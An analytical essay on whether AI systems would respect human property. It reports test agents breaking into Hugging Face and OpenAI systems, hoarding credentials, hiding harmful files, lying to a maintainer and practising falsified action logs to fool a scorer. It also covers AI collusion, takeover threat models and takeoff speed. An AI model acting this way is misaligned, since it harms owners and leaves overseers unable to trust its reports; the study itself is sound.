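It would be more worrying if agents began to gather resources with no particular use in mind, as instrumental convergence predicts. The reasons they gave show signs of this. Two-thirds were interested in login details or computers that might be useful later, and 44% were exploring to see what they could find. By 13 July the agents had also gained administrator's access to one of OpenAI's internal systems, and the investigators aren't sure what they used it for, if anything. The agents also knew that Hugging Face's computers had an owner, unlike the ramps and blocks in the hide-and-seek experiment.

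Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to help the others. Several ran experiments on themselves that were likely to end their run, because the results might help the group cheat. Nobody had assigned them to care about other agents. Their doing so may be a harmless by-product of training them to cooperate, but it shows that an agent can pick up an aim during a task that it was never given.

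### How the agents dealt with each other and with outsiders

The message board also gives some evidence about whether AIs keep their bargains, though explicit exchanges were rare because most agents gave away what they knew. Two agents agreed to look after a file for each other in case one of them crashed. In another case, an agent had promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own chances. It tried to put this off for two hours, but after another agent pressed it to keep its word, it decided that fairness required it to go ahead. The investigators noticed no agents that relied on the work of others while contributing nothing.

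As in any market, the agents also needed to know who they were dealing with. Anybody could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted that it had impersonated another by accident. Some agents then began to sign their messages with a code that others could check. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had set up signatures and sent 429 signed messages in total.

The agents were much less honest with outsiders than with one another. Some gave harmful files innocent descriptions so that Hugging Face wouldn't notice them, and the agent in AISI's test used made-up people to lie to a maintainer. This looks uncomfortably like the farmer and the hen, since the agents could trust one another while they robbed somebody else. But almost all of them were copies of one model with the same objective, so they would have gained little by cheating one another. AIs with different owners and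 competing goals might treat one another differently.

The agents also were not buying and selling for profit, so tests in which an AI runs a business, such as Anthropic's Project Vend and Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, are more direct evidence of whether it would pay its suppliers and refund its customers.

In one of Anthropic's runs, Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish its software, and thought it needed a phone number to get the address. It couldn't find a free number and had no money, so it tried several ways to get some, all of which failed. Salib and Goldstein would say that an AI with a bank account could have paid for the number, but Mythos 5 wanted it as a step towards an attack, so money would have made the attack easier. Property makes lawful work more attractive to an AI only when lawful work can get it what it wants.

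### Why impossible tasks bring out the worst

AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, and the attack on Hugging Face began with agents whose tasks were impossible. We would expect this of an AI that dislikes breaking rules, but only somewhat.

Suppose finishing a task is worth 100 units to an agent. If the agent breaks the rules, it has a 60% chance of finishing, but it counts breaking them as a loss of 20 units. Breaking the rules is then worth 60 − 20 = 40 units. Following them is worth 100q, where q is the agent's chance of finishing honestly, so the agent breaks the rules when q is below 40%.

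| Chance of finishing honestly | Value of honest work | Value of breaking the rules | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 40 | Works honestly |
| 50% | 50 | 40 | Works honestly |
| 30% | 30 | 40 | Breaks the rules |
| 0% | 0 | 40 | Breaks the rules |

The agent has the same values in every row, but it never misbehaves on easy tasks and always misbehaves on impossible ones, so a tester's findings would depend on which tasks they chose. The agent would stay honest on an impossible task only if its dislike of breaking rules were worth at least 60 units.

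This is some evidence that present AIs are partially aligned. An agent with no regard for rules would break them whenever that raised its chances even slightly, so it would also break them at 50%. The hesitation in the records, Astra's requests for permission and the research model's decision to stop are also consistent with partial alignment.

However, an agent that cared nothing for rules could behave in much the same way. If breaking into other people's computers takes effort and usually doesn't help, such an agent would still do it mainly when honest work had failed. It is hard to tell from test results alone whether an agent mildly dislikes theft or just wasted effort. The agents' private reasoning helps somewhat, because some of them mentioned ethics, but these concerns rarely changed what they did.

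Better models won't necessarily face fewer impossible tasks, because people will want to use each new model on problems that the last one couldn't solve. An AI with a fixed, limited dislike of breaking rules would therefore keep being tempted to break them, and each time it would be more able to do so.

### From weak systems to strong ones

Restraint is weak evidence of an AI's values if it had no real chance to steal, but AIs have quickly become better at breaking into well-defended systems. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time it tried to break in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. A typical successful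 run by the newer model cost $168 and took about 15 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

The agents were assigned to attack the network, so the result is evidence of ability, not misconduct. The test was also easier than a real break-in, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network was small and had no security staff to respond, and a mistake in the setup gave the agents a head start. If Sol had left such a network alone in ordinary use, that would have been almost no evidence that it respects property, because it couldn't have got in. The same restraint from a later model would be stronger evidence.

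Even the strongest of these models is very far from being able to seize mines, power stations or land. The prize in all the tests was a passing score, so neither restraint nor misconduct in them shows much about how an AI would respond to a much larger prize. Breaking into a company for a better score shows that an agent will ignore an owner's rights when they are in the way, but not that it would aim to take everything the owner has.

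More testing would help detect only some kinds of AI that would steal. Suppose a model would steal for itself in one run out of every 10,000, whatever the circumstances. In 122 runs, testers would have about a 1.2% chance of seeing it steal at least once. In 141,006 runs, they could expect to see about 14 cases, if they recognised them. But neither set of runs would expose a model that was still waiting until it was almost certain to succeed.

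A more capable AI could also make these records much less reliable as evidence by falsifying them to deceive people. The agents at Hugging Face worked out how to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records contained small trials of the technique. All the trials the investigators found were easy to spot. The agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer and very rarely mentioned deceiving people.

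Training may correct some of this misconduct, as Tice and colleagues' results with much smaller models suggest. Anthropic has said that it will train against the kind of persistence Mythos 5 showed, and OpenAI's figures suggest that it had already reduced some kinds of overreach between Sol and Astra. But in AISI's simulation of a situation modelled on earlier failures, Astra overstepped more often than Sol. Testers can look for failures they already know about, but AISI describes finding new ones before they happen as an urgent, unsolved problem.

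## Whether a minority of expropriating AIs could prevail

Even if most AIs respect property, a few that don't might still ruin everyone else. The danger depends on how fast those few grow compared with the rest, how far ahead of its rivals the most capable AI is, and whether other AIs would stop them or join them.

### Counting models

All copies of a model have much the same disposition, so running a million copies of an honest model adds little to the chance that an expropriator exists somewhere. Training a new model adds much more. Suppose developers independently train 20 models, and each has a 5% chance of being an expropriator. The chance that none is an expropriator is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one is about 64%.

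| Chance that each model is an expropriator | 5 models | 20 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | Almost 100% |

Unless developers become extremely reliable or train very few models, somebody will probably build an expropriator sooner or later.

Similar training makes real models less independent than this. In the extreme case, a shared flaw makes either all 20 models expropriators or none of them. This lowers the chance of having any expropriators from 64% to 5%. But it raises the chance that 11 or more of the 20 are expropriators from less than one in a billion to 5%, and in that case no honest models would be left to contain them. Anyone who relies on an honest majority should therefore prefer independent models.

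Some models also run on far more computers than others. If the one expropriator among 20 models were the most popular, its copies might make up a third of the world's AI workers at the start.

### Which group grows faster

Suppose expropriating AIs begin with 1% of all resources and double their holdings every year, while everyone else's holdings grow by 50% a year. The AIs' holdings then rise by a third each year relative to everyone else's, because 2 divided by 1.5 is about 1.33. After about 16 years, the AIs hold half of all resources.

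| Year | Expropriators' share of all resources |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 8 | 9% |
| 16 | 50% |
| 24 | 91% |

If the expropriators began with 0.01% instead of 1%, the time they would need to reach parity would only double, from 16 years to 32.

The example assumes that stealing makes AIs grow faster, which isn't obvious. Suppose honest and dishonest AIs are equally good at investing, and both earn 50% a year. To double their holdings each year, the expropriators must also steal half as much as they already own. While they hold 1% of all property, they need to steal only about 0.5% of what everyone else has, and the victims might not notice. By the time they hold 30%, they would have to steal over 20% of everyone else's property every year. Theft can therefore help a small group grow quickly at first, but the group can't keep growing that fast without being noticed.

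Expropriators might have a more lasting advantage from avoiding costs that honest AIs bear. An honest AI pays rent to landowners, taxes to governments and wages to anyone it employs, and it obeys rules about pollution and safety. An AI that ignored all of these obligations could reinvest more of what it produced, even if it never robbed anyone again.

Sanctions can reverse the result. To stop the expropriators from increasing their share, the others would have to seize or destroy a quarter of the expropriators' holdings at the end of each year, which would reduce their annual growth from 100% to 50%. If sanctions reduced their growth to 40%, their share would fall from 1% to about 0.3% in 16 years.

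Taking a quarter of the expropriators' holdings is much easier early on. When they hold about 1% of the world's resources, that quarter is about 0.25% of the total. Once they hold half, it is an eighth of the total, and taking it would mean a war between equally strong sides. An honest majority therefore protects owners only if it notices the expropriators and acts while they still hold little.

### Copying the winning strategy

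In some games, the second player can't have a guaranteed winning strategy, because if one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use it too. This proof works only in games where an extra move never hurts. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) applies a looser version of the idea to competition between AIs that serve humans and AIs that don't.

Suppose humans and their aligned AIs control 99% of resources, and an unaligned AI controls 1%. If the unaligned AI finds a good way to gain influence, the majority can split into 99 groups with 1% each, and every group can do the same. On average, the majority then ends up with 99% of the influence. It could do better by working together to shut the unaligned AI down. In the growth example, if the expropriators doubled every year because they had designed a better chip, everyone else could adopt the design and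 double every year too, so the expropriators would stay at 1%.

Humans don't yet know what they will want in a thousand years, which could give an AI with one fixed goal an advantage. Christiano argues that the majority doesn't have to know yet, because it can acquire resources that are useful for many goals and decide later what to do with them.

The assumption requires the majority's AIs to be about as capable as the unaligned ones and to really work for the majority. If developers could make an AI loyal only by making it less intelligent, the unaligned AIs would find strategies nobody else could carry out. Christiano also discusses ten other ways the assumption could fail.

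An expropriating AI could threaten to release a deadly disease unless humans handed over their power stations. The disease wouldn't hurt the AI, which doesn't need clean air or a working immune system. An AI working for humans can't make the same threat in return, because its goals include keeping the potential victims alive.

A willingness to destroy resources gives expropriators a similar advantage. Suppose an expropriator holds 1 of the world's 100 units of resources. It starts a war that destroys 90 units and leaves it with 5 of the remaining 10. The expropriator is now five times as rich, while everyone else has gone from 99 units to 5. The majority would gain nothing by copying this strategy, because even if it won everything left after the same war, it would have only 10 units.

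Humans may also save less than an AI that cares only about the distant future. Christiano thinks this would give the AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic competition. He worries that people will hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. That AI would compete for influence from then on, so the mistake could be very hard to undo.

If the winning strategy is theft, honest AIs could keep up with the thieves by stealing too, but that would hardly help the people they stole from. The majority of AIs might keep 99% of the world's resources while human owners lost all of theirs. The strategy-stealing assumption is therefore about how influence is likely to be divided between groups of AIs, and it protects human property only if the AIs with most of the influence hold that influence on humans' behalf.

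### One thief against everyone else

A more optimistic view is that if a firm run by misaligned AIs started stealing, it would have to fight not just weak humans but every other AI firm, as well as governments with their own AIs and a strong interest in keeping order. In one version of the argument, a cat-food company stops making cat food and tries to conquer the world so that it can eventually make as much as it likes. Rival companies that kept developing new flavours would take its customers, and police who specialise in stopping coups would probably defeat it.

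This argument is persuasive for a firm that has no large technical lead. The cat-food company would be risking everything against opponents who were richer, better prepared and already in power. The argument also holds if the other firms are all selfish, since they could still want protection from thieves.

But firms that want protection may not pay for it, because each would rather leave the job to another. Suppose a thief costs each of 20 AI firms 1 unit a year, and stopping it would cost 10 units. Together the firms would spend 10 units to save 20 in the first year alone, but a firm acting alone would spend 10 to save 1. A government can solve this by taxing every firm half a unit and hiring police, so the claim relies more on governments than on rival firms.

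The police would need AIs too. If one of the world's 20 models was an expropriator, a police force that ran entirely on one model would have a 5% chance of running on the expropriator. A force that used five models would have a 25% chance of including it, but the other four could investigate it. Governments could also ban a model from sensitive work as soon as anybody caught one copy stealing. That would work well against careless thieves, but much less well against a model whose copies all waited for the same opportunity.

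People who make this argument accept that AIs might keep property rights for themselves and treat humans like farm animals. They think the world would be unlikely to reach that point gradually, because a property system that includes everybody attracts the most users. This may be true while humans are valuable customers, but it is less convincing once they no longer are. The United States took the Cherokee's land while continuing to protect the property of its own citizens.

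### One AI far ahead of the rest

All the arguments about rivals and police assume the rivals are strong enough to matter. Assadi accepts that his argument fails without this assumption. If an AI could kill every human by itself and then build advanced nanotechnology in three days, he writes, it would have no practical reason not to steal everything. It wouldn't need other AIs' trust, it wouldn't fear being robbed next, and humans would have no rival's territory to move to.

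In a footnote to *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares count any amount of machinery as one AI if its parts don't seriously compete with one another as it grows. A single dominant AI could therefore consist of ten million copies of a model, provided they all worked towards the same end. They don't claim that one AI will definitely come to dominate, and they describe this as a hard question.

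Whether a minority could prevail depends largely on takeoff speed, or how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the expropriators in the growth example doubled their resources every month while everyone else took a year to double theirs, they would go from 1% of all resources to half in about seven months instead of 16 years. Courts and legislatures would struggle to respond in time.

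The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is that AIs could improve AI. Better software would let a company run more or better AI researchers on the same computers, and those researchers would then improve the software again. But the easiest improvements usually come first, so each new one may take more work.

Assadi uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth to compare these two effects. The model depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

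To see why, suppose AIs do all the research, the number of computers is fixed, and software that is twice as efficient doubles the amount of research done each month. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones take as long as this:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
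| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

Estimates of r are very uncertain. Assadi notes that r is usually below 1 in fields with reliable measurements, such as soybean farming, but that estimates for semiconductors range from 2.5 to 5. For software, he trusts the data on the chess program Stockfish most, because researchers could count the changes programmers made to it. These data also give the lowest estimate. Other estimates use much rougher measures of effort, such as the number of computer science degrees awarded in Britain. He thinks there is perhaps a 50% chance that r has recently been above 1 in AI.

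However, he puts the chance of a software-driven explosion at only 5–10%. Past progress in AI relied on rapidly growing supplies of computing power and data as well as on research. An explosion would happen too fast for anyone to build many more chips, and AIs would have to produce all the new data themselves. An AI can learn more about chess by playing against itself, but it can't learn geography that way. With those supplies fixed, more research effort would probably achieve less than it did in the past.

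Assadi also expects AIs to become useful at different tasks at different times. Models could solve olympiad mathematics problems while they still had trouble booking a flight. If abilities remain this uneven, AIs and humans will need each other for a long time, and AIs will come to depend on human property law before they can do without human work. Any particular weakness may soon disappear, so the argument holds only if some important weaknesses last for years.

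### Newer evidence on takeoff speed

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more human researchers or more computing power. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one score.

By their figures, making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score by 6.5 points. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those 6.5 points would also have to make AI research about 2.7 times as productive, a gain of roughly 15% per point.

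In early 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. By April 2026, engineers at Anthropic said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Scores rose by about 16 points over the same period, so a rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. At that rate, making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient makes research only about 1.8 times as productive, so the acceleration would die out.

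The estimate is likely too high for the period it covers, because engineers probably overestimate how much AI helps them. But it is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain from each point has been rising. They cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing used by its internal coding AIs grew a hundredfold in six months. In a note METR (2026) published in July, two of them call the paper's estimates "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

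The best evidence against an acceleration is similar to Assadi's. More AI researchers may need more computers for their experiments, and some improved algorithms help only when developers train with more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues also think narrow abilities may accelerate first, especially in fields like mathematics and software where a computer can check the answers. An AI with such a narrow lead would still need people to run the mines and power stations.

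An acceleration could also involve more than software. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model two feedback loops that can strengthen each other. Progress in one area of research can help another, and a richer economy can pay for more research. This makes rapid growth easier to achieve than in a model with software alone. For owners, a loop that runs through chip factories and the rest of the economy is probably less dangerous than one inside a single company's data centre, because other firms would see it happening and many would own part of what it required.

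*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that the most extreme form of explosion, in which capabilities approach infinity by a fixed date, is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. It could happen only if the time needed for each round of AI improvement fell rapidly towards zero. A minimum of a few weeks to train and test each new model, for example, would rule it out.

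But growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. Suppose a new generation of AI arrives every three months, and the first is 2 times as capable as the one before, the next 4 times, then 8 and 16. After a year, the newest AI is 1,024 times as capable as the original. A competitor one generation behind would have an AI only a sixteenth as capable, which could easily leave it unable to defend itself against the leader.

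*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 28 September 2026) warns that such an explosion could turn modest leads into decisive ones. Its 22 authors include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

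They point out that Anthropic reported AIs doing 26% of its AI research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. They think full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to a field where only thousands work on the most advanced models. According to the Chinese news report *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* (Dong, 2026), they cite central estimates of r between about 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If AIs did all the research and returns stayed that high, the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half, so that what had been a year's progress would take about five weeks.

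At that pace, a company with a three-month lead would be ahead by two and a half years of progress at today's rate. But Assadi doubts the condition about returns. InfoCom reports that the authors themselves say hardware limits, tasks that are hard to automate, or diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion.

Assadi's figure of 5–10% now looks too low. He published it in January 2026, before Anthropic reported a large rise in automated research, and newer estimates of r are mostly above 1. His point about fixed computing power is still a good one, but nobody has measured how much that limit would slow AIs down, so it is hard to say how much higher the figure should be.

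An intelligence explosion also wouldn't necessarily leave one AI in charge. Two companies might go through it within days of each other, or a government might stop the leader until others caught up. And the leading AI might not be an expropriator. If each of 20 models independently has a 5% chance of being one, and all are equally likely to get ahead, the leader also has a 5% chance. That is much lower than the 64% chance that at least one of the 20 is an expropriator, but owners would have no way to recover if the leader was one.

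### Whether AIs would collude

A group of AIs that cooperated perfectly could rob humans as safely as a single dominant AI. Assadi accepts this, since he thinks property rights exist to solve coordination problems. AIs without such problems wouldn't need property rights.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest several ways AIs might achieve this. The AIs could inspect one another's minds for dishonest plans, or redesign their own minds so that others could read them easily. They could also merge into one AI, or jointly build a successor that served all their goals, with each of them watching the work.

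Such methods would be valuable to AIs that might otherwise fight. Suppose two equally strong AIs want the same 100 units of resources, and a war would destroy 20 of them. Each has a 50% chance of winning the remaining 80, so a war is worth 40 units to each on average. A joint successor that divided the resources equally between their goals would be worth 50 to each. Both would prefer to build it if each was confident it wouldn't secretly serve the other.

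Assadi doubts they could be so confident. Even rational parties can fail to make a deal if they have private information or can't bind themselves to keep their promises. An AI might not be able to prove how strong it is without showing its opponents where it is weak. It might also promise to share the proceeds of a theft, then become much stronger and keep everything.

Sharing the numbers that make up their neural networks wouldn't necessarily help AIs trust one another, because these networks are opaque even to the AIs that run on them. In this respect they are more like brains than ordinary programs, which mathematicians can sometimes prove will behave in a certain way. Assadi points out that humans can scan one another's brains too, and this hasn't made them trust one another.

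He finds treaty bots more interesting. A treaty bot is an AI that the parties to an agreement build together to enforce it, much like the joint successor that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. But one party might hide a back door in the bot, and a less capable party might not know how to look for one. The builders would also have to give the bot exactly the goals they had agreed on. Gans's paperclip AI refused to build a powerful helper because it couldn't give the helper exactly the goals it wanted.

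Assadi's objections are strong against AIs that resemble today's, but weaker against AIs that can redesign themselves. Today's AIs are opaque because of how developers build them, and a superintelligence might be able to build something easier to inspect. AIs that could reliably read and shape one another's goals would have solved much of the problem of aligning AI. If they did so while humans were still in charge, developers might use the same methods to find the expropriators. The danger is greatest if AIs discover these methods first and keep them secret.

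AIs that are copies of one model with the same goal don't need any of these methods, since they have nothing to bargain over. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, nearly all of them copies of one model, began working together without a treaty or a way to read one another's minds.

An expropriating AI is more likely to be exposed if it needs help from many independently trained models. Suppose it needs ten, and each has a 20% chance of reporting the plan to humans. The chance that none of them reports it is only about 11%. If it needs only two, the chance is 64%. Owners are therefore safer when no small group of models controls everything an expropriator would need, such as the power grid, the chip factories and the police.

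Governments could improve these odds by offering a large reward to the first AI that reports a plot and can prove it. But if AIs could inspect one another's minds, a plotter could approach only those that were sure to agree, and there would be almost no chance of a report. Honest AIs could also use inspection, by refusing to deal with any AI that wouldn't allow it. The effect would then depend on what the majority checked for, because AIs that checked only whether a partner would rob other AIs could all pass and still rob humans.

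Assadi argues that a large difference in ability to coordinate needn't lead to theft. Amazon has far better lawyers, software and logistics than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't take his ice cream. The example shows that weak and strong parties can live under the same law, but Amazon would face a much stronger government if it robbed him. If Amazon and a few similar companies ran the government, the seller would have more reason to worry.

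Humans would find it hard to join in the AIs' agreements. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if an AI proposed building a joint successor that both it and humans could trust, humans couldn't design a trustworthy one or tell which of the AI's designs would cheat them. Humans could ask another AI to inspect the design, but they would first have to know that the inspector was honest. Its past work would help them judge this where they could check the results, but would help much less if two AIs agreed about everything humans could verify in the next three months and disagreed about what the successor would do in five years.

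## What owners would keep if AIs did not steal

If AIs that would seize property take little or nothing, either because other AIs contain them or because nobody builds them, owners could still do well or badly. That would depend on how much the remaining AIs add to owners' property and how much they charge for this or secretly divert.

### One owner's account

We can compare how an owner with 100 units of property would fare in a year under each of the five kinds of AI and in a year without any AI. The figures are only illustrative.

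| Kind of AI | Adds | Takes | Owner ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expropriating AI | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Tribute-taking AI | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| No AI | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Trading AI with alien goals | 50 | 45 in pay | 105 |
| Partially aligned AI | 50 | 10 diverted | 140 |
| Aligned AI | 50 | 0 | 150 |

An owner gains from a misaligned AI if it adds more than it takes, whether by charging or stealing. The partially aligned AI steals 10 units, but its owner still ends up 35 units ahead of an owner who hires an honest AI at a high price. That price depends on competition. If several AIs could do the job and one would do it for 5 units, the owner would keep 145. An AI with no rivals could charge nearly all of the 50 units it adds.

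The table also treats each AI's conduct as fixed, although a partially aligned AI might steal far more once it could. If it takes everything with probability q, its owner keeps 140(1 − q) units on average. That is better than 105 from the honest AI only if q is below 25%, and better than having no AI only if q is below about 29%. Anyone for whom losing everything would be a disaster would want q to be much lower.

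### Costs to everybody else

The account also covers only the person who uses the AI. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, imagines a businessman called Bob who could buy an AI that devises business strategy. His business would thrive with it and struggle without it. He suspects that if people keep buying such AIs, the AIs will control everything within several hundred years. He probably buys one anyway, just as firms buy petrol vehicles even when their managers expect a climate catastrophe. In the end, the AIs put all the resources in the universe into creating many thriving 21st-century businesses, because that is their goal.

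Suppose Bob's AI adds 50 units and diverts 10, but also makes each of 1,000 other people lose a tenth of a unit. Bob gains 40 and the others lose 100 between them. Now suppose all 1,001 people start with 100 units and buy an AI like Bob's. Each gains 40 from their own AI and loses 100 to everyone else's, so each ends up with 40. Anyone who refused would end up with nothing, so they all have a reason to keep buying, even if they understand what is happening.

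Grace argues that this disaster requires both a misaligned AI and a user who knowingly accepts the bargain. It can happen without theft, so a law against theft wouldn't prevent it.

### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humans could lose nearly all their influence in a similar way without any AI plotting against them. In their view, economies and governments have served people fairly well because they needed people to run. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so a firm that wants to make money mostly has to hire people and sell them things. Governments need people to pay taxes, work in offices and fight wars, and even a tyrant needs human police, who might refuse his orders.

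If AIs did all this work for less, firms and countries would no longer need people to do it. A firm that kept its human staff would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that kept human soldiers might fear one that had replaced them. People would stop training for jobs they expected machines to take. They could try to use the government to protect their place in the economy, but companies that profited from AI would have more and more money to lobby against them.

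Kulveit and colleagues think it is easy to overlook how much this dependence protects us, because we have never seen institutions without it. For the same reason, nobody has direct evidence of how such institutions would behave. The closest cases are rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from oil or similar sources and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. These cases support the argument, but the effect isn't inevitable. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though it also still needs Norwegians to work and pay taxes.

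### Growing richer with a shrinking share

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control less and less of the economy, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

The first could happen if humans owned everything at the start and their holdings grew by 10% a year while the whole economy grew by 30%.

| Year | Human holdings | Whole economy | Human share |
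|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 5 | 161 | 371 | 43% |
| 10 | 259 | 1,379 | 19% |
| 20 | 673 | 19,005 | 3.5% |
| 30 | 1,745 | 262,000 | 0.7% |

After 20 years without theft, humans own almost seven times as much as they did at the start, but only about 3.5% of the total.

Whether this would make anyone poorer depends on whether AIs want the things people need. Suppose a plot of land costs 10 units in year 0, so someone with 100 units could buy ten plots. If land prices rise as fast as the economy, one plot costs about 1,900 units in year 20, while the 100 units have grown to 673, enough for only about a third of a plot. People who already own their plots can stay, but tenants may have to leave. Anyone who owned no land would then be disempowered in absolute terms, not only relative to AIs.

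It may be a long time before the owners of natural resources receive most of the world's income. Trammell and Patel, an economist and a podcaster, estimate in their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* that these owners now receive only about 5%. They also point out that the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. But they expect resource owners' share of income to rise to 100% if robot factories and solar panels eventually fill the world.

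### Why owners would fall behind

The example assumes that human holdings grow more slowly than the economy. If humans start out owning everything, it isn't obvious why they would fail to own whatever comes next.

Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, answers this question with the history of the landed aristocracy. When the Industrial Revolution began, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics. Over the next 100 to 200 years, they lost most or all of their importance, in many countries without violence. Much of the new wealth came from factories and railways, which could grow far faster than the rent from farmland. Many industrialists began with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so they needed little of the aristocrats' money.

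Humans could try to avoid the same fate by buying a small piece of every company, but the fastest growth often happens in companies too new for most people to invest in. Trammell and Patel report that private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

Beren also argues that investors can't capture all the value of a project they don't fully understand. If an AI knows a machine is worth 100 units to it, and the human seller would accept 60, the AI keeps the other 40 and can invest them. Shareholders have a related problem, because managers know much more about a company than its owners do. Humans might therefore lose control of AI-run companies long before they lost their shares.

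Even small losses of this kind add up. If humans lose 1% of their share to AIs in every round of investment, their share halves after about 69 rounds. That would take almost 700 years if a round lasted ten years, but less than six years if it lasted a month.

This argument requires AIs that can own property, or at least control it for their own purposes. Beren would like to prevent such AIs from emerging, and thinks there is little commercial reason to build them. But some people want to give AIs legal rights so that the AIs have less reason to steal. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, points out that AIs with property rights would end up owning all the capital even if they respected everything humans owned. Giving AIs these rights might therefore prevent theft, but it could also speed up the decline in humans' share. An owner might reasonably accept that, since 3.5% of a vastly richer economy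 is much better than nothing.

Beren expects most people to live far better than they do now even as their share shrinks, and thinks their political power will outlast their economic power. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* suggests that a peaceful, gradual loss of share is much less troubling if we think AIs deserve to inherit the future as our children do. That argument doesn't address whether owners will still be able to afford rent.

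### Taxpayers and pensioners

A tax on AIs could stop humans' share from falling to zero. In the example with 10% and 30% growth, suppose governments took 1% of everything AIs owned each year and gave it to people, who invested it along with the rest of their wealth. Humans' share would then settle at about 6%, and their holdings would grow as fast as the economy.

Paying for people's basic needs would take even less. By year 20 the economy is 190 times its original size, so about half a percent of its output would equal its entire output in year 0. Zvi likewise thinks a very small tax could keep everyone in great comfort, as long as humans stayed in control and could collect it.

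In 2026, Patel argued in the first post of the series *Classical Liberal AGI* that AIs might pay such a tax for the same reasons that workers pay for pensioners. Americans with six-figure incomes pay roughly 20% of their income to old people. Few would choose to give that much to a 70-year-old stranger, who might be a millionaire. They pay because becoming an outlaw or leaving a country where their business is doing well would be worse.

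AIs would also need to have something to lose. Patel thinks they will at first, because humans own the computers, factories and power contracts. A group of AIs could build its own civilisation in the desert, but AIs that leased car factories from humans would grow faster. He warns that AIs might leave or rebel if humans taxed them at 99% or forbade them to work.

The comparison explains well how a group can support people it doesn't love. But pensioners have two advantages that humans might lack. They make up a large part of the electorate in a state where votes matter, and the workers who support them expect to grow old themselves, whereas no AI will ever become human. Patel's argument about leasing also weakens once AIs have built enough factories of their own.

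A reader commenting on Patel's post objects more broadly that groups that lost all their economic power, such as the European aristocracy, have rarely if ever kept their political power. The reader adds that the American government can govern a company as large as Apple partly because the government's power rests on people, who still do most of the economy's work.

The aristocracy is a useful but imperfect example. Aristocrats lost power to workers and industrialists whose support governments needed more. Yet rich countries spend a great deal on children and people too ill to work, who have no economic weight either. These groups have relatives and friends who vote and pay taxes. If AIs did all the work, humans would have no relatives among those with economic weight.

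Relying on taxes could also make people more vulnerable. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AIs took over people's jobs and governments paid those people an income, citizens would come to depend on a state that no longer depended on them, and would lose their economic leverage over it.

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive this. They suggest that real power may come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to make them, and that advanced technology could spread the power to destroy quite widely. They want people to have enough of this power to demand a say, but not enough to devastate the world. They compare this to fitness, which used to come from physical work and now has to come from the gym.

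Kulveit replied in a comment under their essay that the threat wouldn't work, because an engineered disease kills people but does much less harm to a state that runs on machines. Kulveit also argued that if the threat did work, a state would see a large, free population as a danger and have a reason to control or shrink it. This seems right about biological weapons. Sabotage of power lines or data centres might be a better threat, but an AI police force would presumably be good at guarding them.

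### Who would own the capital

So far we have treated the owners as one group with 100 units, but real owners are very unequal. Trammell and Patel ask what would happen to these owners if machines could do all work and human property stayed secure.

Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. Extra hammers are of little use without more workers to swing them, so when the rich accumulated more capital, each unit of it earned less and workers' wages rose. Robots that can swing the hammers would end this correction. Almost all income would then go to whoever owned the robots, and inequality would keep growing as Piketty described.

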